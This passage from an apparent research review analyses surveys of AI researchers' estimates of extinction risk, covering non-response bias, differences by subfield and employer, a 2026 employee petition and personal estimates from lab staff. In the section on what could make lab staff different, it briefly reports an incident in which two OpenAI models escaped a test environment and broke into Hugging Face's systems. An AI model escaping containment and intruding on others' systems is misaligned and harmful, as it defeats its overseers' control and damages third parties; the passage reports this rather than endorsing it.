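The extremes are implausible because they require all the non-respondents to be on the same side. Limiting how much worry could affect a researcher's likelihood of responding gives a more plausible range. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as unworried ones in 2023, the true share of worried researchers was about 24%, and if they were half as likely, it was about 55%.

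### How non-response could create or hide a trend

A constant bias has little effect on a trend, but a bias that changes can look like a change of opinion.

The table above suggests how this could have happened. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of worried answers per 1,000 invitations fell only from 63 to 56, while unworried answers rose from 68 to 91. Researchers may have become less worried. But the 2023 survey may also have drawn answers from more unworried people, because AI Impacts offered everyone $50, which it had done only in the final round of 2022, and because far fewer people left the survey early.

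The first two rows below show how the published results could have arisen if 40% of researchers were worried in both years. The last two rows are an invented case in which non-response hides a real change. "Worried" means giving the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%, and "answered" means answering the long-run impact question.

| | Truly worried | Worried who answered | Unworried who answered | Worried among those who answered |
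|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40% | 15.7% | 11.3% | 48% |
| 2023 | 40% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 38% |
| Invented wave 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| Invented wave 2 | 50% | 12% | 18% | 40% |

In the first pair, nobody changes their mind. The response rate falls by about 2 points among worried researchers and rises by about 4 among unworried ones, which alone lowers the measured share of worried researchers by 10 points. In the second pair, the true share rises by 10 points, but the survey shows no change because worried researchers have become less willing to respond. None of AI Impacts' checks could detect changes in response rates this small.

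A change in who responded may explain part of the 2023 drop on the long-run impact question, but probably not all of it. If the 2023 sample had contained many more unworried people, answers to the extinction questions should have fallen too, but their means hardly moved. The small number of answers in 2022 could have hidden a modest fall.

### Missing extremes or a missing middle

Non-response can also make researchers look more or less divided than they are. Suppose 10,000 researchers each have one of five levels of concern about AI. In the first case below, most of the indifferent researchers in the middle ignore the survey, and in the second, those at both extremes tend not to answer.

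| | None | Slight | Moderate | Strong | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: all researchers | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Response rate | 20% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Respondents | 300 | 400 | 150 | 400 | 300 |
| Case 2: all researchers | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Response rate | 10% | 15% | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents | 250 | 300 | 350 | 300 | 250 |

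With an overall response rate of about 15%, a survey can show two peaks of opinion in a field that has only one, or a single peak in the middle of a field that is split into two camps.

The first case is a reason to distrust any survey that finds two camps among people who volunteered to discuss a controversial subject. ESPAI's published shares point to one peak near zero, so the greater danger is that it missed a second camp. Such a camp would have to be very reluctant to respond. In 2023, 10% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 25% or more. If people with such high estimates were half as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 18%. For their answers to be as common, per percentage point of probability, as answers between 10% and 25%, they would have to be about one-fourteenth as likely to respond as everyone else. A smaller difference in response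 rates would be enough to hide a narrow cluster, for instance at 50%.

### Researchers nobody invited

Response rates cover only people on the mailing list. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names in 2023 and found working email addresses for 85% of them.

A larger group could not be on the list, including staff at AI companies who have stopped publishing. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI research was "becoming rapidly privatised" when they ran their survey. If companies publish less, some of their researchers drop off the list between waves, and a change in the results may reflect their absence.

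ESPAI's six venues also don't include the specialist conferences on computer vision, language processing or robotics, although some researchers in those fields publish in both kinds of venue. The UCL team chose its online repository partly because researchers in firms and the public sector use it, but the team's list left out anyone who had not posted a paper there.

Both surveys also excluded researchers who publish only in Chinese, and reweighting the existing answers cannot recover their views. The UCL survey was available only in English, and everyone on its list had published in English, as had the researchers at ESPAI's venues. Of the UCL respondents who named the country they worked in, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and only 8% in China.

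## Do views follow subfield?

A machine learning researcher's specialty or background is a poor predictor of how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. People who work on existential risk give estimates several times higher than machine learning researchers in general, though much of that gap may come from who chooses to work on existential risk and how the surveys worded their questions. Showing that consolidation, the degree to which a person's group predicts their answer, has grown would require comparing groups' views on risk over several waves of a survey, which nobody appears to have done.

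### Differences within ESPAI

Comparisons within one survey are the easiest to interpret because the wording is the same for everyone. Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but they used the answers to study rates of progress and don't report views on risk by area.

The closest evidence on whether views follow subfield is a comparison of publication venues, which covers only forecasts of timing. For 35 of 38 forecasts, researchers who published in the two original conferences and those who published in the four added venues gave dates less than a year apart. Venue is also a poor guide to specialty, since all six venues publish work from many areas of AI.

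Seniority made little difference to how worried respondents were. Among those with at least 100 citations, 62% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with at least 10,000 citations.

Newcomers were slightly more worried than people with longer experience. The share who put the risk at 5% or more was 54% among people with at least five years in their field and about 61% among the rest, assuming each group made up about half of the sample. That gap would account for only about 0.5% of the variance in whether people gave an answer that high.

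The published medians by region and by prior thought show a similar picture. The first two columns come from the long-run impact question.

| Respondents in 2023 | "Extremely good" | "Extremely bad" | Extinction questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Studied in North America | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Had thought more about the subject | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Had thought less about the subject | 10% | 5% | 5% |

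People who had studied in Asia gave higher medians both for an extremely good outcome and for extinction, as did people who had thought more about the subject, so neither group fits the usual division into optimists and pessimists.

The identical medians for "extremely bad" could conceal real differences, as the unchanged overall median did between 2022 and 2023.

Grace and colleagues also report a much larger effect of prior thought, but their figures conflict. In one table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought about them "a little" or "very little". The first group's reported median of 5% can't also be right, because if 71% of its members answered above 10%, its median must be above 10% too.

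The 71% also doesn't fit the whole-sample total. Together, the two groups would contain about 1,000 people who answered above 10%, but only about 1,020 of all 2,704 respondents answered 10% or more. That would leave about 20 among the other 970, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Checking the public data could show which. Until then, the medians of 9% and 5% on the extinction questions are better evidence that people who have thought more about the subject are more worried.

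Only one group comparison covers all three waves, and it concerns timing. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America. The 2017 paper on the first wave reported forecasts of 30 years for the Asian group and 74 years for the North American group, a gap of 44 years. In 2023, the Asian group's forecast was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. The gap may have narrowed, but the two figures use different comparison groups. Neither figure shows whether views on extinction have moved apart or closer together across regions.

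### Researchers who work on language

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with human language, and large language models came out of it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of NLP researchers from May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. It analyzes answers from 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. They make up 5% of the roughly 6,300 people who met that condition. The sample is skewed towards the United States, and also towards Twitter users, since 37% of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter.

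Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

ESPAI collected its 2022 answers that same summer, and 48% of its respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. We can't conclude that NLP researchers were less worried than other machine learning researchers, because the surveys asked different questions. "Plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another. A nuclear war might also fall far short of extinction. ESPAI's question had no time limit and asked people to assume HLMI. Some NLP respondents said they would have agreed with a milder comparison than nuclear war. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all, because people choose how to build and use it.

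Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic because AI already harms them disproportionately. But in the 2023 ESPAI, women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. The link between gender and worry may therefore depend on what kind of catastrophe the question brings to mind.

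Even minority status explains little of the disagreement. Its correlation with responses to the catastrophe statement was 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the variance. Respondents also listed their subfields, such as machine translation or text generation, but the ten strongest links between background and opinion all involve sector, gender, location or minority status. This is the most direct evidence on whether specialty predicts opinion within a branch of AI, and it suggests that specialty matters little.

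#### What did they think their colleagues believed?

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess, in bands of 20 percentage points, what share of NLP researchers would agree with each statement. Respondents were fairly accurate about AGI. They expected a roughly even split, and 58% agreed that AGI should be an important concern for the field.

Michael and colleagues write that only two issues proved noticeably more controversial than respondents had expected. Neither concerned catastrophe, so researchers don't seem to have badly underestimated how divided their field was about that danger.

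On some related questions, respondents overestimated how divided they were. For example, they guessed on average that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did.

Respondents also thought their colleagues were more pessimistic than they actually were. While 87% said future NLP research would have a positive effect on the world, the average guess at that share was over 15 points lower. Michael and colleagues suspect that pessimists are overrepresented in public debate. They add that people who don't know how their colleagues answered tend to guess near 50%, which would make them underestimate agreement on any lopsided question.

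#### Did the answers form camps?

Because all respondents saw the same statements, this survey is better suited than ESPAI to measuring constraint, the degree to which people's answers to different questions are correlated. Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis, which identifies combinations of answers that tend to vary together. If the field had been split into two camps that disagreed about nearly everything, a single combination would have explained most of the variation.

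The leading combination explained 11.7% of the variance and mostly separated people who had faith in ever-larger models from people who didn't. The next three explained between 4% and 5.5% each, and it took 34 combinations in all to reach 80%. Michael and colleagues concluded that a few opposing camps would describe the field poorly.

The belief that a catastrophe is plausible featured strongly in only one of the top four combinations of views. That combination also included the views that much NLP research is of dubious value and that work on explaining AI models is on the wrong track. In this survey, then, fear of catastrophe was linked partly to doubts about the field, as well as to the belief that AI is advancing towards AGI.

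Some respondents were again both hopeful and worried. Of those who expected NLP to do good in the future, 32% thought a catastrophe was plausible, compared with 60% of those who didn't expect it to.

### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents?

A later and much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), came to the opposite conclusion. It reported that AI experts cluster into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. "P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

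Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the AI safety fellowship in Cambridge where he was doing the project. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field based the statements on 42 interviews in which AI researchers responded to arguments about existential risk. He used a language model to extract the main objections from the transcripts and turned the most common ones into statements.

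Field then calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of statements correlated. People who thought that catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals, and that people can always turn AI off if it behaves badly. He called this the tool perspective. People who thought that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, which he called the agent perspective.

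These correlations are evidence of constraint, but they don't show that researchers form two groups. Strong correlations would also appear if researchers were spread evenly from unworried to very worried. The unworried would agree with the tool statements, the worried would agree with the agent statements, and people in between would give middling answers to both.

To find groups, Field would have had to sort the respondents, for example with a cluster analysis, and test whether two groups described them better than one. He reports no such test and doesn't say how many people held each perspective. His chart of the two perspectives also includes only the statements with the strongest correlations and links only those that correlate at 0.25 or more, which makes the pattern look tidier than it is in the full set of answers.

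Judging by his own figures, many people held parts of both views. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, a tool belief, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks, an agent belief. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both.

The standard deviations ran from 1.03 to 1.32 on the five-point scale. An even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would produce 2, so the field isn't divided that way. But an even split between "agree" and "disagree" would produce 1, so the standard deviations alone can't show whether researchers fall into two milder camps.

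Others have since repeated the stronger claim. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, cites Field as having identified "two polarized camps", one with a low p(doom) and one with a high one. But Field's finding was about links between beliefs rather than groups of people, and the published results contain no probabilities from respondents.

#### Seven safety researchers

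Field's survey shows a clear difference between safety researchers and everybody else. On the five-point scale, safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. These averages and the overall standard deviation imply that about a fifth of the variance in answers lies between the three groups.

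Nearly all of the difference between groups comes from the safety researchers. Without them, the share of variation between groups falls to about 1%, no more than chance would produce. The safety researchers' published averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Most had come through the same fellowship.

The share of variance also depends on how many safety researchers a survey includes. They made up about 9% of Field's sample. If they were 2% of the whole field and held the same views, they would account for only about 5% of the variance in views. A survey that oversamples them will show more consolidation than one that samples the field at random.

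The same few people may explain part of Field's finding on familiarity. He asked how well respondents knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

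People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. If the seven safety researchers rated their knowledge two points higher than everyone else did (the overall standard deviation was 1.3 points), the correlation would be about −0.16 even with no link between familiarity and opinion among the other researchers.

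Some contrasts were larger. Among people who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field doesn't report these figures without the safety researchers, so it isn't clear how far the link holds among other machine learning researchers.

### People who work on existential risk

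In surveys, specialists in existential risk give much higher estimates than ESPAI respondents. In February 2026, attendees at an invitation-only summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published was 25%, and the mean was 34%. In 2023, the closest ESPAI question, on extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

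In an earlier survey, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also found high estimates. In 2021 he wrote to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two causes. The median answer was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

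Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Karger and colleagues asked several groups, including both kinds of expert, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The table includes these results alongside the others.

| Respondents | Outcome | Cause | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI | 5% |
| Summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 25% |
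| Bensinger, 2021 | A drastically less valuable future | Too little safety research | 20% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | A drastically less valuable future | AI not acting as intended | 30% |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | Extinction | AI | 3% |
| Karger and colleagues, existential-risk experts | Extinction | AI | 4.75% |

The gap between AI experts and existential-risk experts almost disappears when both groups answer an identically worded question. The 95% confidence interval was 0.5% to 10% for the AI experts and 1.9% to 14% for the 15 existential-risk experts, so a large difference in either direction is still possible. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave the lowest estimates, with a median of 0.38%, about an eighth of the AI experts' median.

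The summit question was much broader. It covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and its version of disempowerment didn't have to be as severe as extinction. Respondents could have counted a future in which people hand control to AI systems and live well afterwards. Bensinger's question was broader still, because it covered futures in which humanity survives and stays in charge but achieves far less than it could have. The summit also took place more than two years after the last ESPAI wave, and machine learning researchers' views may have changed in that time.

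Summit attendees would probably still give higher estimates than ESPAI respondents if both groups answered the same question, because an event about existential risk mostly attracts people who already take it seriously. But the existing surveys can't show how much higher.

The specialists also disagreed among themselves. The standard deviation of their answers was about 24 points, slightly more than the 22 points that Grace and colleagues report for the 100-year question. Half of the answers from the summit were between 14% and 50%. If the two groups were the same size and the questions were identical, the 20-point gap between their means would account for only about 15% of the total variance, and disagreement within each group would account for the rest.

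The specialists' answers were closer together in relative terms. Their upper quartile was about 3.6 times their lower quartile. On the ESPAI question, the ratio was at least about five, since the lower quartile can't have been above the median of 5% and the upper quartile was 19.9 percentage points above the lower. Existential risk specialists mostly agree that the danger is substantial, but some think it several times more likely than others do.

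### Does studying the risk raise concern?

Field thinks much skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. If he is right, researchers should become more worried as they study the subject, and the gap between specialists and others should shrink as the arguments spread. Field's results on familiarity fit this view, as does the difference in ESPAI medians between people who had thought more about the subject and people who had thought less.

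The opposite explanation fits just as well. A researcher who already fears that AI could end humanity has a good reason to read about it, learn the terms and look for a job in AI safety. Grace and colleagues point out that people in their own data who think a lot about the subject may do so because they are concerned.

Selection could explain the whole gap. The most worried quarter of ESPAI respondents probably put the risk of extinction or comparable disempowerment at 39% or more on average, as calculated in an earlier section. If existential-risk organizations recruited only from that quarter, their staff would have a higher average estimate than the summit attendees even before studying the risk.

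Selection also works in the other direction. Researchers who study the arguments and find them weak are unlikely to stay in the field, so a survey of specialists will miss most of them. And people who think AI is likely to be catastrophic may decide not to help build it, so authors at machine learning conferences may be less worried, on average, than the whole group that considered joining them.

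Field's survey included a small experiment that could help separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, then asked about the nine statements again. Three of the texts, including one by Stuart Russell, warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

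Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews are robust. It could equally mean that the experiment was too weak. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and they spent less than five minutes on it. Specialists have usually spent years on the subject among colleagues who share their concern, which a short excerpt can't reproduce. The result still counts against the idea that skeptics would change their minds as soon as they heard a good argument.

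A better test would record researchers' estimates before they chose a specialty and again several years later. If future safety researchers were already more worried at the start, selection would be part of the explanation. If their estimates rose more than those of similar colleagues who went into other areas, the more likely cause would be studying the subject or working alongside worried people.

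The answer affects how to interpret any future rise in consolidation. If more jobs open in AI safety and worried researchers move into them, specialty will become a better predictor of opinion even if no one's views change.

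## Do views follow employer?

Surveys have found that university and company researchers think an AI catastrophe is about equally likely. They differ more on whether to trust AI companies and whether the public worries too much. No published survey appears to compare staff at named laboratories, and the 2026 petitions and personal estimates from those laboratories are a poor substitute.

### Universities and companies

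Three large surveys allow a comparison of views by employer. Grace and colleagues give medians by sector for the 2023 ESPAI. In the UCL survey, 77% of the 4,260 respondents worked in universities or research organizations and 23% in industry or government. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew drew them from authors and presenters at 21 conferences and surveyed them between August and October 2024.

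| Survey | Answer | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | "Extremely bad", median | 5% | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Extinction questions, median | 5% | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | "Extremely good", median | 10% | 12.75% |
| UCL 2024 | Hype is the greatest worry | 4% | 7% |
| UCL 2024 | Jobs are the greatest worry | 7% | 9% |
| UCL 2024 | The environment is the greatest worry | 2% | 0% |
| Pew 2024 | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |

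The ESPAI medians suggest that company researchers were slightly more hopeful than academics and equally worried. But both groups could have a median of 5% even if 30% of one and 49% of the other put the risk at 10% or more.

Grace and colleagues don't publish means or the number of respondents for each sector. If about 15% of respondents worked in industry, the same assumption used in the earlier calculation on non-response, then about 400 industry respondents answered the long-run impact question. Comparing them with the roughly 2,300 others would often fail to detect a gap of less than 7 percentage points in the share who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance.

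In their check on non-response, Grace and colleagues also looked up the employers and other characteristics of 369 respondents. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link with answers about when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out overall, and the only links they describe involve gender and region. But a sample of that size might include only about 55 people from industry, too few to reliably detect a gap much smaller than 20 points.

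O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked whether "members of the public worry too much about the risks of AI", and people in firms were more likely to agree. Someone could agree without dismissing extinction risk if they think the public worries too much about chatbots and too little about losing control of AI. Similar shares in each sector agreed that most people don't understand AI's potential risks.

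O'Donovan and colleagues expected worries to differ by sector, and they compared how often each sector named particular ones. They report no difference on existential risk, but they don't say whether they tested for one. A test could easily have missed a modest difference. Even if the whole 23% worked in firms, only about 850 of them named a worry, so a gap such as 3% in universities and 5% in firms would be near the limit of what the survey could detect.

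The difference on jobs could be due to chance. It is at most about twice its standard error, and with 51 categories of worry, two or three gaps of that size would probably appear even if the sectors had identical views. The 3-point difference on hype, however, would be hard to explain by chance in samples of this size, even if its reported p-value is wrong. The paper gives the same p-value, 0.00002, for hype, the environment and a third comparison unrelated to employers, which may be a copying error.

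Pew's 21-point gap is the largest of these differences, but if the two groups were the same size, sector would account for only about 4% of the variance in answers. Company researchers were judging companies like their own, so their answers could reflect loyalty or inside knowledge. The gap could also arise because people who distrust AI companies avoid working for them. The question doesn't measure how likely either group thinks a catastrophe is.

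Field's much smaller survey did ask about catastrophe, but the slight difference it found between academics and company researchers could be due to chance.

### Why "industry" is too broad

In these surveys, the industry group includes both a researcher at Anthropic and one who improves product recommendations at a retailer. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are a small part of industry, and some of their leaders have warned of extinction for years. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

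Other AI companies rarely discuss the subject. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what leading developers say about extreme risks. It found that Anthropic had published several analyses of them, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and its leaders did not discuss them. Google DeepMind's leaders regularly raised extreme risks in interviews, but its parent company's leaders did not.

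If staff at different companies differ as much as their companies' public statements do, a comparison of universities with "industry" could miss those differences. As an invented example, suppose a survey of 1,000 researchers counts as "worried" anyone who gives extinction at least a 10% chance.

| Employer | Researchers | Worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 600 | 240 | 40% |
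| Laboratories that warn of extinction | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Other companies | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| All companies | 400 | 160 | 40% |

Researchers at universities and companies appear equally likely to be worried, but laboratory staff are more than twice as likely to be worried as researchers at other companies. The share of variance between groups (see the earlier section on measurement) is 0% when all companies form one group and 5% when laboratories form their own.

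Grouping all companies together can also create a false trend. Suppose the next survey reaches 200 people from the laboratories and 200 from other companies, and the share worried within each group is the same as before. The figure for all companies would rise to 50%, creating a 10-point gap with universities, even though nobody had changed their mind.

A survey that reported results separately for named laboratories would need many respondents from each. It would also have to reach staff who don't publish, whom ESPAI leaves out.

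### Pacing the Frontier

Without such a survey, people have looked to petitions. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026. The signers ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warn of a "real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They don't mention extinction, give a probability or ask any company to slow down now.

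A GitHub user called akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatures | Share of all signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The organizers don't say how many employees were eligible, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's staff were the most likely to sign. In a company of 3,000 people, 533 signatures would be 18% of the staff, and in one of 6,000, 9%. It's also unclear whom to count, because the signers include recruiters, sales staff and a content producer as well as researchers, and those listed under Google include people outside Google DeepMind.

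Signatures give a minimum number of supporters. Someone who did not sign may oppose the statement, but may also have missed it, disliked one phrase, avoided petitions on principle or wanted stronger demands. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signatures a day later, and the software developer Simon Willison found 1,324 in early August. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* put the total at roughly 1,400 in September. More than 250 people who were absent from the first day's list had therefore signed later.

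The number of signatures also depends on what a statement demands and how employers view it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed were therefore hardly defying their managers.

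An October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until it could be done safely, was harder to sign. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among the signers, none of them from the corporate leadership. Nine months later, almost ninety times as many Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but this does not mean that ninety times as many had become worried.

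Signers also had different reasons. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that the world must slow down to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not yet consider the pace of development dangerous but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. The Decoder concluded from such comments that the signers don't agree. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

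We therefore can't infer someone's estimate of extinction risk from their signature. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% could sign because preparing the tools seems like an easy precaution, while another who puts it at 50% could refuse because the tools will take too long to develop or because they fear what governments would do with them. To learn how views are distributed, someone would have to ask a random sample of staff, including those who would never sign anything, to estimate the probability of extinction.

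### Personal estimates from laboratory staff

Several employees of AI labs published their own estimates in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI developers believed their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Peak reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and gave a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave extinction at least a 10% chance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

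Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described public alarm at learning that AI researchers routinely give odds of 10%, 20% or far more. But a 10% estimate doesn't distinguish laboratory staff from other researchers. Fortune (2026) noted that Hubinger's figure was close to the 2022 ESPAI's median of 10% for loss of control. In 2023, about half of the respondents to that question, most of whom probably worked at universities, answered at least 10%.

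The figures aren't strictly comparable, though. Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years and only the death of all humans, so his answer to the broader ESPAI question might be much higher. "At least 10%" is a lower limit, so Nanda's best guess could be much higher too.

The larger problem is that employees choose whether to speak publicly. Hubinger works on preventing AI systems from acting against people's wishes, and Nanda recorded his estimate for a collection of video testimonials by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, so neither is likely to be typical of his company. But staff in the Palisade videos also said that laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, which could keep other worried employees quiet.

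Claims about colleagues' views are even harder to use as evidence. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at Anthropic, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad. "Could" is consistent with a probability of 1% or 50%, and a safety researcher's impression of what developers believe probably comes mostly from nearby colleagues.

### What could make laboratory staff different?

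If a proper survey did find that laboratory staff were more worried, or less, there would be several possible reasons.

The most obvious reason to expect less worry is that employees whose pay and shares depend on AI have a motive to believe, or at least say, that it is safe. The UCL result on public worry and the Pew result on trust both fit this explanation. But critics of the laboratories suspect the opposite effect, that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the products are. Employees in the Palisade videos insisted that their fears were sincere, though they would presumably say so in either case.

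Laboratory staff also see models before anyone else. Nolan links the July statement to an incident in which two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. People who can study such failures in detail may become more worried, or may find them easier to fix than outsiders assume.

Selective hiring and resignation could make views differ between employers even if employment changes nobody's mind. Anthropic may attract people who already fear advanced AI and want to help make it safe. Fortune (2025) reported that SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. For moves between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These figures don't show what the engineers believed, and many may have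 moved for better pay or prospects.

In a fast-growing company, selective hiring can change the average view quickly. Suppose 40% of a laboratory's 1,000 employees are worried, and it hires 500 more, of whom 70% are worried. The worried share rises to 50%. It can fall again if worried employees resign. Anthropic lost one such employee when Coxon left, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* and had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic.

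The before-and-after test suggested for safety researchers in the previous section could also show whether employers change researchers' views or attract people who already hold them. Researchers would have to start giving estimates as doctoral students and continue after they left a company. The analysis would have to compare people in similar roles, because the staff of a laboratory with a large safety team will look more worried than the staff of one without.

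To test whether access to unreleased models changes views, a company could survey staff just before and after they first use one, and survey colleagues still waiting for access at the same times. If using the model changes people's minds, the answers of staff with access should change first, and outside researchers' answers should follow once the model is public.

Financial interest is harder to isolate because nobody assigns shares at random. Researchers could compare employees in the same role who hold very different amounts of stock, or survey the same people before and after they sell. They could also randomly promise some respondents full anonymity and tell others that their employer will see their answers. This would show how much respondents adjust what they say, but not whether money had also influenced what they believe.

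## Have views moved since 2023?

AI Impacts ran another ESPAI wave in 2024, and other teams have surveyed AI experts since October 2023. Most of these surveys can't show whether views on extinction have changed, because their questions and respondents differ. In one survey, reported in November 2026, more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. Differences in wording or respondents could explain all of the apparent large change from 2023.

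### A fourth ESPAI wave

In July 2025, Effective Altruism Forum user AlexChalk asked for newer surveys that supported ESPAI's median of 5% (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). Grace replied two days later that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon.

AI Impacts has since published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The respondents had all published at leading AI venues, as in earlier waves. AI Impacts describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because its own 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents.

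AI Impacts' short description of the new wave contains no figures on extinction, and the subtitle is weak evidence that worry has grown. "Sooner than we thought" suggests that forecasts for advanced AI moved earlier again, but worry did not rise between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier. "Unsafe" would also have fit the 2023 results, in which nearly half of respondents gave extinction or comparable disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

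The 2024 wave is large enough to be compared with 2023 much more precisely than the 2022 wave could be. If AI Impacts divided the questions among respondents as it did in 2023, about 1,540 people answered the long-run impact question and about 750 answered the general extinction question. The margin of error for a change in the mean on the extinction question since 2023 would then be about 2 points, compared with almost 4 for the change between 2022 and 2023. A rise in the standard deviation from 23 to 26 points would also probably be too large to be chance.

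The 2024 answers could also help explain why worry fell on the long-run impact question. The share of respondents giving "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If it returned to 48% in a survey with the same question order and payment as in 2023, that would suggest those features had not caused the fall. If it stayed near 38%, that could reflect either a lasting change of opinion or a continuing effect of the new design.

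### A majority for slowing down?

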